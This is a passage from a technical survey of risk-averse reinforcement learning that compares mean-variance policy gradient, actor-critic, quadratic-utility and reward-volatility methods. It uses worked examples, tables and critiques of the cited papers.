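
Line 1 keeps a running estimate of the mean, moving it a fraction α of the way towards each new return. Line 2 does the same for the variance, using R² − Ĵ² as a rough estimate from one episode. If the estimated variance is within the limit b, line 3 updates the policy with an ordinary policy gradient step for the mean. Otherwise, the step is the same as with a variance penalty of λ = 2κ(V̂ − b), which grows with the excess.

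The running estimate Ĵ solves the double sampling problem because it comes from earlier episodes, which are separate samples from the current one. But those episodes came from slightly different policies, so the method uses two timescales, with the policy changing much more slowly than the estimates. The step sizes, α for the estimates and β for the policy, must both shrink slowly enough that their sums are infinite and fast enough that the sums of their squares are finite, and the ratio β/α must go to zero. For example, α could be 1/k^0.6 and β could be 1/k after k episodes. After 10,000 episodes, α is about 0.004 and β is 0.0001, so Ĵ reflects roughly the last 250 episodes, during which the policy has hardly changed.

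Under these conditions, Tamar and colleagues proved that the policy converges with probability 1 to a local optimum of the penalised objective. The proof treats the policy as fixed while the estimates converge, then treats the estimates as exact while the policy changes. It assumes that the objective is smooth and has countably many local optima, and it gives no rate of convergence.

The policy update printed in the 2012 paper has R² − 2Ĵ where line 3 has R² − 2ĴR. The missing R must be an error, because the printed form subtracts a reward from a squared reward and contradicts the paper's own formula for the gradient of the variance. Without the R, the update would penalise the second moment instead of the variance, since z averages 0 and therefore 2Ĵz does too. In the one-step task at p = ½, the penalised quantity would have a slope of 2 instead of 1. The paper's update for the Sharpe ratio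 includes the R, as does the version of the algorithm in the tutorial slides of Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017), *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control*.

### What a local optimum means for the limit

The one-step task also shows that the convergence result does not guarantee the best policy. With a variance limit of ½, the best policy gambles with probability 0.29. With a finite κ, the agent settles on a probability slightly or far above 0.29, depending on κ, and from some starting points it ends up gambling all the time.

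| κ | Gambling probability after a cautious start | Variance | Starting points that lead to always gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | above 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.54 | above 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.295 | 0.504 | above 0.995 |

Always gambling (p = 1) has a variance of 1, twice the limit, but is a local optimum for every κ. The slope of the variance, 2 − 2p, is zero at p = 1, so gambling slightly less often lowers the mean but hardly changes the variance. For κ = 2, always gambling has the highest penalised objective, 0.5, compared with 0.375 for p = ½.

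Tamar and colleagues suggest solving the problem for one value of κ, then raising κ and continuing from the last solution. An agent that starts at p = 0.1 gets close to the best policy. One that starts at p = 0.8 with κ = 2 learns to always gamble, and later increases in κ don't change this. If it had started with κ = 10, it would have settled at p = 0.32. A user should therefore check the variance of the trained policy and try several starting policies.

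### Comparing a policy with a slightly changed copy

Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs*, consider tasks that never end. In the discounted version, they maximize the mean discounted return from a fixed start state, subject to a limit on the return's variance. In the average-reward version, they limit the variance of single-step rewards instead. Their algorithms are actor-critic methods, in which a critic estimates the value of the current policy and an actor adjusts the policy. The critic learns the mean and second moment by temporal-difference learning with features.

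The gradient of the second moment is difficult to estimate step by step. The recursion for the second moment contains the reward times the mean return from the next state, so the gradient of the second moment at the start state depends on the gradient of the mean at every state the agent may visit. The two gradients also weight states differently. With γ = 0.9, a state the agent reaches at step 10 has a weight of 0.35 in the gradient of the mean and 0.12 in the gradient of the second moment.

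Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh avoid both difficulties with a method called simultaneous perturbation. The agent runs two policies, one with the current parameters and one with every parameter randomly raised or lowered by a small amount h. The critic estimates the mean and second moment of the return for both. For each parameter, the agent then divides the difference between the two policies' estimates by the change in that parameter. This takes two runs however many parameters there are, whereas changing the parameters one at a time would take two runs for each.

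A single estimate mixes the effects of all parameters, but averaging over the random signs separates them. Suppose the true slopes for two parameters are 3 and 1. If both parameters change in the same direction, both estimated slopes are 4. If they change in opposite directions, the estimates are 2 and −2. The two cases are equally likely, so the averages are 3 and 1. A curved objective adds a bias proportional to h.

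The actor then moves the policy along (1 + 2λJ)∇J − λ∇M, where M is the second moment. The algorithm also learns λ, raising it when the estimated variance exceeds the limit b and lowering it when the variance is below b. The user sets only the limit, which Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh consider more natural than choosing a weight. The algorithm needs three step sizes, with the critic changing fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest. A version for the Sharpe ratio has no λ, so it needs only two step sizes and can work with a single run.

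They proved that the algorithm converges close to a local saddle point. There, no small change to the policy improves the penalised objective, λ no longer changes, and the policy satisfies the limit according to the critic's estimates. But some tasks have no such point. In the one-step task, the score p − λ(2p − p²) curves upward in p, so for any fixed λ the agent moves towards p = 0 or p = 1, and gambling with probability 0.29 is an unstable equilibrium.

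Suppose the policy must keep p between 0.01 and 0.99, and λ starts at 0. The agent moves to p = 0.99, where the variance is almost 1, and λ rises. Once λ passes 50, the agent drops to p = 0.01. The variance is then far below the limit, so λ falls, and when it reaches about 0.5 the agent returns to p = 0.99. If the algorithm caps λ below 50, the agent stays at p = 0.99 and exceeds the variance limit. The squared penalty of Tamar and colleagues can hold a policy near p = 0.29 because its effective λ falls as soon as the variance does.

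### Replacing the squared mean with an extra variable

Liu and colleagues keep the one-episode update but remove the squared mean from the objective. With a fixed λ, maximising J − λ(M − J²) is the same as maximising

(J + 1/(2λ))² − M,

because the two differ only by a positive factor and a constant. The square of any number u is the largest value of 2uy − y² over all y, which occurs at y = u. The agent can therefore maximise

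2y(J + 1/(2λ)) − y² − M

over the policy and y together. For a fixed y, this expression contains J and M only as plain averages, so a single episode gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient. Xia and Yu's planning method uses the same idea when it guesses the mean and corrects the guess, and y also has a meaning as a target for the return.

After each episode, the agent makes two updates:

1. y ← y + β₁(2R + 1/λ − 2y)
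2. θ ← θ + β₂(2yR − R²)z

The first update moves y towards J + 1/(2λ). When y reaches that value, the second update matches the policy step of Tamar and colleagues with a fixed λ, apart from a factor 1/λ, so in practice the two algorithms do almost the same arithmetic. But both updates here are ascent steps on the same function, so the policy does not have to move ever more slowly than y. Liu and colleagues object to methods with several timescales partly because the step sizes are hard to tune.

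Updating one group of variables at a time is called block coordinate ascent. The second update uses the new y, which depends on the return of the current episode, so the two factors are not quite independent. This leaves a small bias proportional to the step size, which the convergence proof accounts for.

With shrinking step sizes, the gradient of the new objective converges to zero on average. But a zero gradient does not guarantee a good policy. In the one-step task with λ = 1, the gradient is zero at p = ½ and y = 1, where the score is −¼. Always choosing the safe action or always choosing the gamble scores 0, so this is the worst mixture of the two. Random variation between episodes will usually push the agent away from such a point, but the theorem does not rule out convergence to it.

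Because b drops out of these updates, Liu and colleagues choose λ by grid search, with a separate training run for each value. Penalising the squared excess over b would bring b back into the updates, but Kato and colleagues point out that the squared mean would then remain in the gradient even after the reformulation, so the double sampling problem would remain too.

### How many episodes the algorithms need

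Liu and colleagues also bounded the size of the gradient after a finite number of episodes N. If the step sizes are constant and proportional to 1/√N, and the final policy is picked at random from those the agent passed through, the average squared size of the gradient is at most a constant divided by √N. Bringing the gradient down to a size of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes, so halving ε takes 16 times as many.

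REINFORCE has the same exponent when it maximises only the mean, according to *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026). A variance penalty therefore doesn't change the rate, but the constant depends on the noise in the gradient estimate, and the squared return adds to that noise. When only the mean is maximised, algorithms that reduce the noise by reusing earlier episodes need fewer new ones. Many of their guarantees assume that the correction for the change in policy has bounded variance, which may be false in practice.

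For the actor-critic method with two runs, Sangadi and colleagues proved that the size of the gradient falls in proportion to 1/n^¼ after n policy updates. Reaching a gradient of size ε therefore again takes a number of updates proportional to 1/ε⁴, but the critic needs a batch of steps from both policies for each update. An agent that observes whole episodes can use the likelihood-ratio method for variance, as Tamar and colleagues do. Sangadi and colleagues say that the method does not work for variance, which is true of a critic that learns step by step in a discounted task.

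| Method | Task | Data per policy update | Step sizes to tune | Guarantee | Variance limit b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch gradient, as in Luo and colleagues | episodes | two or more episodes | one | unbiased gradient | not enforced; λ is fixed |
| Tamar and colleagues | episodes | one episode | two, with a ratio that goes to zero | local optimum, no rate | approached as κ grows |
| Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh | endless, discounted | a run of each of two policies | three, plus h | close to a local saddle point | met at such a point, if there is one |
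| Liu and colleagues | episodes | one episode | two, which can be constant | gradient of size ε after about 1/ε⁴ episodes | not enforced; λ is fixed |

If an agent can easily run many episodes, the batch method is the simplest, since it needs neither an extra variable nor a second timescale. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh note that running several episodes with each policy also reduces the algorithm of Tamar and colleagues to a single timescale. They warn that the noise in the gradient grows with the length of the episodes, because z sums a term from every step. A critic can reduce this noise, but it introduces bias if its features cannot represent the true values.

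Xia and Yu criticise learning methods of this kind for converging slowly and only locally and for needing a lot of data, though their own planning method also converges only locally in general.

### Policies that cannot see their running reward

The policies in these algorithms usually depend only on the current state. In the test problem of Tamar and colleagues, for example, an investor sees the current interest rate and how the money is divided between assets, but not the gains so far. An efficient policy may need to depend on those gains, as the coin task showed.

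The gradient makes the loss visible. At any step, let B be the reward from before the step and F the reward from this step onwards, so that R = B + F. The present action cannot change B, so terms that contain only B average to zero. With a variance penalty λ, the factor that remains for this action is

F − λF(F + 2(B − J)).

The past reward B does not cancel, so the learning rule uses it even when the policy cannot use it. A further reward adds to the variance when B is above the mean, but when B is far below the mean, it brings the return closer to the mean and the penalty becomes a bonus.

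In the coin task with λ = 3, suppose the agent always tosses the coin and then adds 1 with probability ½, whatever the coin paid. The mean return is 1. The factor for adding is 1 − 3(1 − 2) = 4 after a 0 and 1 − 3 = −2 after a 1. Each outcome of the toss has probability ½, so the slope is +2 for the probability of adding after a 0 and −1 for the probability of adding after a 1. An agent that sees its running reward raises the first probability and lowers the second until it adds only after a 0, which scores 1. An agent that sees only the current state has a single probability to adjust, with a slope of 2 − 1 = +1, so it ends up always adding, which scores 0.75.

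The remedy, as in planning, is to include the running reward in the state. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) does this with accumulated cost, for fixed-horizon tasks and risk measures applied to the total cost. A policy gradient method needs only one more input to the policy, not a larger table. The updates stay the same, but the policy must be flexible enough to act differently at different totals. Local optima remain. If an agent sees its running reward but starts by always adding, the slope for adding after a 1 is +½, so it never finds the better plan.

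## Maximising expected quadratic utility

The learning methods described so far need a running estimate, an extra variable or a second run, because the variance contains the square of the mean. Kato and colleagues, who presented their method at a NeurIPS workshop in 2021, avoid the squared mean by training the agent to maximise the average of a utility function, which assigns a value to each return. They argue that the policy that maximises this average is efficient. The latest version, revised in November 2024, is Kato, Nakagawa and colleagues (2020), *Mean-Variance Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Dynamic Financial Investment*. It has a new title, a fifth author and a convergence result, and it adds the running reward to the policy's inputs.

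### A target for the return

The utility of a return R is αR − (β/2)R², where α and β are positive numbers that the user chooses. It rises with R at first, then levels off and falls. The peak is at R = α/β, which is the target return ζ. Completing the square gives

αR − (β/2)R² = (β/2)[ζ² − (R − ζ)²].

The term ζ² is the same for every policy, so maximising the expected utility means minimising E[(R − ζ)²], the expected squared distance of the return from the target. Only the ratio of α to β affects the choice of policy.

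Let J be the mean return, and write R − ζ as (R − J) + (J − ζ). In the square of this sum, the cross term averages zero, because R − J does. Hence

E[(R − ζ)²] = (ζ − J)² + Var(R).

The agent therefore minimises the squared shortfall of the mean from the target plus the variance. For the three efficient schedules of the selling task, the sums are:

| Lots sold in periods 1, 2, 3 | Mean | Variance | ζ = 55 | ζ = 57 | ζ = 70 | ζ = 90 |
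|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 51 | 0 | **16** | 36 | 361 | 1,521 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 55 | 25 | 25 | **29** | **250** | 1,250 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 57 | 125 | 129 | 125 | 294 | **1,214** |

With a target of 55, the agent sells everything at once, although the schedule 2, 1, 0 has a mean of 55. Selling everything at once always misses the target by 4, so its expected squared error is 16, compared with 25 for the schedule 2, 1, 0. Among the fixed schedules, selling everything at once is best for targets below 56.125, the schedule 2, 1, 0 for targets from there to 81, and selling one lot per period for higher targets.

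### Learning from one episode

The expected squared distance contains E[R] and E[R²] but not the square of E[R]. The agent can therefore estimate its gradient without bias from a single episode, which avoids the double sampling problem. With z again the gradient of the log-probability of the episode's actions, the update after an episode with return R is

θ ← θ + η(αR − (β/2)R²)z,

where η is the step size. There is no estimate of the mean to maintain and no second step size to tune. The squared return is still there, so the update remains sensitive to outlying episodes. As with the variance gradient, subtracting a baseline reduces the noise.

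In the 2021 version, Kato and colleagues did not include the running reward in the state. In the current version, Kato and colleagues do, because the value of further reward depends on how much the agent already has. With B again the reward before a given step and F the reward from that step onwards, dividing the utility by β and dropping the terms that the present action cannot change leaves

(ζ − B)F − F²/2.

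The agent weights future reward by the remaining gap to the target. In the coin task with ζ = 7/6, adding 1 is worth 7/6 − 1/2 = 2/3 after a 0 and 1/6 − 1/2 = −1/3 after a 1. An agent that sees its running reward adds 1 only after a 0, which is the best plan for λ = 3. Without seeing the running reward, an agent can only use the average of the two values, 1/6, so it always adds 1.

Replanning is also harmless with a fixed target, because the expected squared distance is an average over single episodes. An agent that has just received 1 evaluates the rest of its episode by the same criterion as before the toss, and still declines to add.

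The current version also describes an actor-critic algorithm. Its critic learns the mean and second moment of the remaining reward, both for each state and for each state-action pair. The actor compares the value of the chosen action with a baseline, the average value in that state. The 2021 version used only the mean and second moment for each state. According to Kato and colleagues, results depend on how well the critic estimates all four quantities, and sample averages can replace some of them.

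### When the best policy is efficient

Suppose that no available policy has a mean return above ζ, and that policy π minimises the expected squared distance between the return and ζ. This expected squared distance equals the variance of the return plus the squared shortfall of its mean from ζ. If another policy π′ dominated π, its variance would be no larger, and its mean would be at least as high but no higher than ζ, so its squared shortfall would be no larger either. At least one of the two terms would be strictly smaller, so π′ would have a smaller expected squared distance than π, which is impossible. So π is efficient.

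The condition applies to all available policies, not only π. Kato and colleagues state it this way in one place, but in another they require only that the mean of the chosen policy be at most ζ, which is not enough. Suppose the agent chooses between a sure 0.9 and a sure 5, and the target ζ is 1. The squared distances are 0.01 and 16, so the agent chooses 0.9. Its mean is below the target, yet 5 dominates it. The argument for the weaker condition covers only policies of equal variance whose means are at most ζ, so it leaves out the sure 5. Kato and colleagues recommend testing whether the average return of the trained policy is below ζ, but this test has the same flaw, since 0.9 passes it.

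The proof gives a better test. If the chosen policy has mean J ≤ ζ, a policy that dominates it must have a higher mean that is no closer to the target, so its mean must be at least as far above ζ as J is below, which makes it at least 2ζ − J. In the example this threshold is 1.1, and 5 is well above it. In the simulated portfolio task of Kato and colleagues, ordinary REINFORCE reached a mean of about 6.7, so the targets of 6 and 4 that they also tried do not satisfy the full condition. The policy trained with a target of 6 had a mean of 4.1, so if it was the minimiser, only a policy with a mean of at least 7.9 could dominate it. With a target of 4, the mean was 2.2 and the threshold 5.8, which REINFORCE exceeded, though with far more variance. The theorem does not cover these two policies, but neither is shown to be inefficient.

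In the selling task, the full condition requires a target of at least 57. No such target leads the agent to sell everything at once, even though that schedule is efficient and a seller who owes 51 needs it. Very cautious users therefore need targets below the highest available mean, which do not guarantee an efficient policy in advance.

### From a penalty to a target

Suppose policy π* has mean J* and maximises the mean minus λ times the variance. For any other policy, with mean J, consider the score E[R − λ(R − J*)²]. This equals the policy's penalised score minus λ(J − J*)², so it is never above the penalised score, and for π* the two are equal. Hence π* maximises this new score as well. Completing the square gives

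R − λ(R − J*)² = J* + 1/(4λ) − λ[R − (J* + 1/(2λ))]².

Only the last term depends on R. A policy that is optimal for a penalty λ is therefore also optimal for the target

ζ = J* + 1/(2λ).

Portfolio theorists used this relation long before it reached reinforcement learning. According to *A Geometric Approach to Multiperiod Mean Variance Optimization*, Chen, Jen and Zionts reported enormous difficulties with the multi-period mean-variance problem in 1971. In *Optimal Dynamic Portfolio Selection*, Li and Ng (2000) derived formulas for the best policy and the whole efficient frontier of an investor who trades over several periods. Dynamic programming fails on the mean-variance objective, so they embedded the problem in a family of auxiliary problems, each of which minimises the expected value of a quadratic function of final wealth. Dynamic programming solves each of these, and they then found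 the one whose solution also solves the original problem. Zhou and Li (2000) applied the same embedding to trading in continuous time in *Continuous-Time Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection: A Stochastic LQ Framework*.

The relation runs in one direction only. Policies A, B and C have means 0, 1 and 2 and variances 0, 1.7 and 3, and no λ selects B. A target of 2.1 does:

| Policy | Squared shortfall from 2.1 | Variance | Sum |
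|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.41 | 0 | 4.41 |
| B | 1.21 | 1.7 | 2.91 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | 3.01 |

The target exceeds every available mean, so the theorem applies and B is efficient. Inverting the formula gives λ = 1/(2 × 1.1) ≈ 0.45, but with that penalty C scores 0.64 and B scores 0.23.

The expected squared distance between the return R and a target ζ is E[R²] − 2ζE[R] + ζ², so policies that are equally good for a given target lie on a straight line in a graph of the second moment against the mean. Mixtures of two policies also lie on a straight line in this graph, but they lie on an arc in the graph of variance against the mean, which is the relevant one for a variance penalty. If the agent may choose randomly between policies, every efficient policy is therefore optimal for some target, including the limiting case of an infinitely high target.

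Without coin tosses, there can also be an efficient policy that no target selects. This would happen to B if its variance were 2.6. With coin tosses, B would no longer be efficient, because a fair toss between A and C would have the same mean and a variance of 2.5.

Several policies may also be optimal for the same target. In the selling task, the mixture of two schedules that is best under a variance limit of 100 is optimal for ζ = 81, but so are both pure schedules and every other mixture of the two, each with an expected squared distance of 701. Minimising this distance therefore does not favour the mixture that is best under the limit.

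Policies like B also occur in finance, although Markowitz's investor can divide money freely. *On the Computation of the Efficient Frontier in Advanced Sparse Portfolio Optimization* (2025) considers investors who may hold only a limited number of assets. In its example with three assets, one of the efficient portfolios cannot be obtained with any weighting of mean and variance. Under such a limit, an investor cannot always combine two portfolios, because the combination may contain too many assets.

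### Methods that move the target

Converting a penalty into a target requires J*, the mean of a policy that the agent has not found yet. Several methods from earlier sections in effect start from a guess of J*, optimise for the corresponding target and correct the guess during training.

Liu and colleagues' policy step is, up to a constant factor, the update for quadratic utility with their extra variable y in place of ζ. Xia and Yu's planning method instead sets y to the mean return of the current policy. Completing the square as before shows that each round minimises the expected squared distance of the return from y + 1/(2λ). This sum appears explicitly in their portfolio formula, and in their example it is 10.39, slightly above the mean final wealth.

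Tamar and colleagues' two-timescale method has the same form when the variance V exceeds the limit b, because its effective λ is then 2κ(V − b).

| Method | Target for the return | When the target changes |
|---|---|---|
| Kato and colleagues | ζ | never |
| Liu and colleagues | J + 1/(2λ) | after every episode |
| Xia and Yu | J + 1/(2λ) | after every round of planning |
| Tamar and colleagues, while V > b | J + 1/(4κ(V − b)) | after every episode |

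In the method of Tamar and colleagues, the target rises without limit as the variance falls towards b, and the agent goes back to maximising the mean.

Kato and colleagues anticipate the objection that their method is merely the others with the squared mean dropped. They answer that it solves an easier problem and still finds efficient policies. Judging from the table, a more precise answer seems to be that the policy update is almost the same, and the methods differ in whether the user fixes the target or fixes λ and lets the target follow the policy.

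When the target changes with the policy, the agent can learn a bad policy from a bad starting point. In the one-step task, the agent gambles with probability p, and the gamble pays 0 or 2. With λ = 2, the target is p + 1/4, and the agent learns to gamble more often whenever the target is above 1. Starting from p = 0.9, the target is 1.15, so p and the target both rise until the agent always gambles. The score is then 1 − 2 = −1, whereas the safe action would score 0. Starting from p = 0.5, the target is 0.75, and the agent learns to play safe. With a fixed target ζ, the expected squared distance is 2p(1 − ζ) + ζ², which is linear in p, so the agent moves in the same direction from every starting point. With ζ = 1/4, the target that corresponds to the safe action when λ = 2, it always learns to play safe.

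An algorithm that updates its target can stop at a policy that isn't optimal. For example, if Xia and Yu's algorithm starts from policy B with λ = 0.45, the target is about 2.11. B is the best policy for that target, so the algorithm stops there, even though C has a higher penalised score.

### Choosing the target

Kato and colleagues suggest three ways to choose ζ. The user can set a target return, derive the utility from economic research or a questionnaire, or try several values and keep the one whose policy does best on held-out data, for example by its Sharpe ratio.

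If the user sets ζ to the return they want, the agent will generally fall short of it. A seller who wants an average of 57 and sets ζ = 57 gets the schedule 2, 1, 0, with a mean of 55. To average 57, the seller has to set ζ above 81, although the resulting schedule never brings in more than 72. ζ is better understood as the return above which the user wants no more reward, rather than as a forecast of the result.

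A questionnaire can put the same question as for λ. Someone who finds a sure 54 as good as the schedule 2, 1, 0 has

(ζ − 54)² = (ζ − 55)² + 25,

so ζ = 67. A user who already has another utility function u can approximate it near a typical return R₀ by a quadratic, whose peak is at R₀ − u′(R₀)/u″(R₀). For the exponential utility −e^(−aR), this gives R₀ + 1/a, which matches the formula for a penalty of λ = a/2. For logarithmic utility it gives 2R₀, or 110 for returns around 55, which selects one lot per period. Selling one lot per period also has the highest expected logarithm of the three efficient schedules.

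Such approximations may work well in practice. Kato and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Kroll, Levy and Markowitz, in which portfolios that maximised other utility functions lay almost on the mean-variance frontier. They also cite critics who find a quadratic too simple to describe real preferences, and work by Bodnar and others showing that the estimated parameters depend on the market model. Users may dislike that a return of ζ + 10 has the same utility as a return of ζ − 10. This can't happen if no possible return exceeds ζ, but that is a much stronger requirement than the one for efficiency. Users may also dislike that the implied penalty on variance, 1/(2(ζ − J)), grows as the mean approaches the target, so an investor with a fixed target becomes more cautious as wealth increases.

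Testing several values on held-out data needs no theory, but it requires a separate training run for each value. In financial data, returns in neighbouring months may be related, which invalidates standard cross-validation. Kato and colleagues therefore report results for several targets in their market data tests instead of selecting one.

The target ζ is in the same units as the reward. If every reward is multiplied by 100, ζ must be too, and if a fixed fee of 60 is subtracted from every return, ζ must fall by 60. But if episode length varies, no single shift in ζ compensates for a constant added to the reward at every step.

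As ζ grows, the agent cares less about variance. Dividing the objective by 2ζ shows that minimising the expected squared distance is the same as maximising

E[R] − E[R²]/(2ζ),

whose second term vanishes as ζ goes to infinity. Ordinary REINFORCE, which maximises only the mean, is this limiting case. The mean of the best policy never falls as the target rises. Once ζ is at least the highest available mean, every chosen policy is efficient, so the variance cannot fall either. Below that level it can. If the agent chooses between a fair gamble on 1 or −1 and a sure 5, it gambles when ζ = 0 but takes the 5 when ζ = 10, and the variance drops from 1 to 0.

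### No variance limit and no guarantee of a global optimum

A user with a variance limit b has to search for a suitable target ζ, because the exact relation between ζ and the variance is unknown. Kato and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training policies for several targets and choosing one with the desired variance. The variance of the best policy rises with ζ once ζ is above the highest mean, so the user can narrow the search by raising the target after a run whose variance is below b and lowering it after one whose variance exceeds b. However, the variance may jump past b. In the selling task with b = 100, targets just below 81 give a variance of 25 and targets just above it give 125. The search succeeds for A, B and C with b = 1.7, because targets between 2 and 2.15 select B, which no penalty can select.

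A policy's variance is never larger than the expected squared distance between its return and the target ζ, and the best policy minimises that distance. If the agent can get a return of c for certain, the best policy's variance is therefore at most (ζ − c)². In the selling task, where the agent can get 51 for certain, this rough bound is 36 for a target of 57. For a target of 81 it is 900, far above the actual variance.

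These statements describe the best policy for a target, which training may not find. In the current version of their paper, Kato and colleagues prove that, in episodic tasks, the gradient converges to zero with probability 1 if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the policy has bounded first and second derivatives. Their policies are three-layer neural networks, for which a zero gradient may mean a local optimum or a flat region. They expect that a convergence rate could be proved for more restricted policies, but do not derive one.

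An agent can settle on a poor plan even when its policy is a small table of probabilities. In the coin task with a target of 0.7, the best plan is to toss and add 1 only after a 0, which gives an expected squared distance from the target of 0.09. Adding only after a 1 gives 1.09, and stopping without a toss gives 0.49. An agent that starts by adding only after a 1 may therefore learn to stop before it learns when to add, and once it no longer tosses the coin, it gets no more experience to learn from.

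Finding the best policy for a fixed target is still NP-hard, even though the objective has no squared mean. In the task that Mannor and Tsitsiklis built from the subset sum problem, some policy has an expected squared distance of 0 from a target of 0 exactly when the list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. A fixed target makes the gradient easy to estimate from sampled episodes, but the agent still has to search for a policy that brings the total reward close to the target.

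## Penalising the variance of single-step rewards instead

Even with a fixed target, an agent has to track its running reward, and its updates contain the squared return of a whole episode. Some researchers avoid both difficulties by penalising the variance of the reward at a randomly chosen step. *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* (Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues, 2019) introduced this variance to reinforcement learning as "reward volatility". One reason was that banks monitor their profits and losses daily, so large daily swings are a problem even if the annual profit is certain. The other was that the reward at one step depends only on what happens at that step, so standard learning algorithms work with little more than a change of reward.

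### A Bellman equation without past rewards

Take a discounted task that never ends, and pick step t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ. The average reward at the picked step is m, and its variance is ν²:

m = (1 − γ) E[Σ γᵗ rₜ],

ν² = (1 − γ) E[Σ γᵗ (rₜ − m)²].

The mean discounted return is m/(1 − γ). Bisi and colleagues maximise m − λν², which is the average of r − λ(r − m)² at the random step. Let X(x, a) be the expected discounted sum of the squared deviations (r − m)² after action a in state x. It satisfies

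X(x, a) = (r − m)² + γ E[X(x′, a′)],

where x′ and a′ are the next state and action. This is a Bellman equation, a recursion of the same form as the one for the mean. It has no product of past and future rewards, so the agent does not need its running reward.

### A bound that fails without discounting

The return's deviation from its mean is Σ γᵗ(rₜ − m). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a weighted sum is at most the sum of the weights times the weighted sum of the squares. The weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1 − γ), so

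(R − E[R])² ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ(rₜ − m)².

The sum on the right averages ν²/(1 − γ). Taking averages on both sides gives the bound of Bisi and colleagues:

Var(R) ≤ ν²/(1 − γ)².

A policy with a low single-step variance therefore has a limited return variance. But the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The formula also covers an episodic task if the terminal state gives a reward of 0 forever. The table shows the formula's values for the one-state task that gives a reward of 1 per step and ends with probability 0.1 at each step.

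| γ | Single-step variance | Return variance | Bound on the return variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.249 | 7.5 | 24.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.083 | 63 | 833 |
| 0.999 | 0.0098 | 87 | 9,813 |
| approaching 1 | approaching 0 | approaching 90 | no limit |

As γ approaches 1, the random step almost always falls after the end of the episode, where every reward is 0. The single-step variance therefore approaches 0, while the return variance rises.

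Without discounting, the single-step variance can be computed over only the steps before the episode ends. If every episode has T steps and each step is equally likely, the same argument gives Var(R) ≤ T²ν². This bound does not extend to episodes of random length. Daluiso, Pinciroli and colleagues (2023), in *CVA Hedging by Risk-Averse Stochastic-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, wrongly state a similar bound for that case, with the longest possible episode length in the factor. Their proof replaces the mean return with the average reward times the episode length, and the two are equal only if the length is fixed. Suppose every step gives a reward of 1 and an episode lasts one or two steps with equal chance. The single-step variance is 0, but the return is 1 or 2 and has a variance of 0.25. Likewise, penalising the single-step variance has no effect on a robot that receives −1 per step until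 it reaches its goal.

### Three tasks with the same single-step variance

Even when episode length is fixed, the single-step variance can give very little information about the return. In each task below, an episode has T steps, where T is even, and every reward is +1 or −1.

| Rewards | Single-step variance | Return variance | Return variance for T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 in turn, with certainty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
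| a new coin toss at every step | 1 | T | 100 |
| one coin toss at the start makes every reward +1 or every reward −1 | 1 | T² | 10,000 |

In all three cases the average reward is 0 and every squared reward is 1, so the single-step variance is 1 and an agent that penalises it has no reason to prefer any of them. With a single toss the return is T or −T, and its variance equals the bound T²ν², so the factor T² cannot be reduced. If the alternating rewards were +1.1 and −1.1, their single-step variance would be 1.21, and the agent would prefer the single toss to the alternating rewards, even though their return is certain to be 0.

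The single-step variance leaves out the covariances between rewards, which make the single toss dangerous. It also counts fully predictable changes in reward over time, as in the alternating task. Luo and colleagues likewise object that it can be positive when the return is certain.

Bisi and colleagues regard this second property as an advantage. In their example, two routes each have a guaranteed return, but the rewards along one swing ten times as much, and that route returns slightly more. An agent that considers the mean and variance of the return always takes the more volatile route, however small the extra return. An agent that penalises single-step variance may take the steadier one, which is what a trader with daily loss limits would want.

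### Trust-region updates

The gradient of m − λν² has the usual policy gradient form, with r − λ(r − m)² in place of r. The m inside the square also depends on the policy, but this adds nothing to the gradient, because r − m averages zero. The agent estimates m from a batch of episodes. If it uses the same batch for the squared deviations, the estimate has a bias equal to the variance of the estimated m, which shrinks as the batch grows. Removing the bias would require three independent batches. Bisi and colleagues accept the bias in their basic algorithm, VOLA-PG.

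Their second algorithm, TRVO, adapts trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much each update may change the policy's action probabilities. It relies on an identity for the score of a new policy:

new score = average of r − λ(r − m)² under the new policy + λ(m′ − m)².

Here m is the old policy's average reward and m′ is the new policy's. The last term is never negative, so an update that raises the average of the transformed reward, with m held at its old value, raises the true score by at least as much.

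In each round, the agent

1. runs a batch of episodes and estimates m,
2. estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the policy's average action under the transformed reward,
3. chooses the policy with the highest estimated score minus a penalty for its distance from the old policy.

The penalty is needed because the data come from the states the old policy visits. It is large enough that, with exact calculations, the score never falls. The practical version approximates these calculations, as TRPO does, so it loses the formal guarantee.

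Bisi and colleagues tested VOLA-PG on a portfolio task adapted from Tamar and colleagues. At each of 50 steps, an investor can move money from a safe asset into assets that mature after four steps and default with probability 0.05. The reward is the change in liquid holdings. When they varied λ, VOLA-PG produced almost the same frontier of mean and variance of the return as the algorithm of Tamar and colleagues, with lower variance of single-step rewards.

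Their other test used daily prices of the S&P 500 share index from the 1980s to 2019. In episodes of 50 days, the agent could bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stay out, and paid a fee whenever it changed position. TRVO had a better frontier of mean and single-step variance than TRPO trained on the exponential utility of each reward, and that version of TRPO became unstable at high risk aversion. VOLA-PG had not converged after the same number of iterations. They did not report return variance for this test, and left testing on data from outside the training distribution to future work.

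### Mean-variance policy iteration

The transformed reward r − λ(r − m)² changes whenever the policy does, so an agent cannot simply hand it to a standard algorithm. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2021), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, remove this dependence with the extra-variable trick of Liu and colleagues, applied to m² instead of the squared mean return. They maximise the average of

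r − λr² + 2λry

minus λy², over the policy and y together. The method alternates between two updates:

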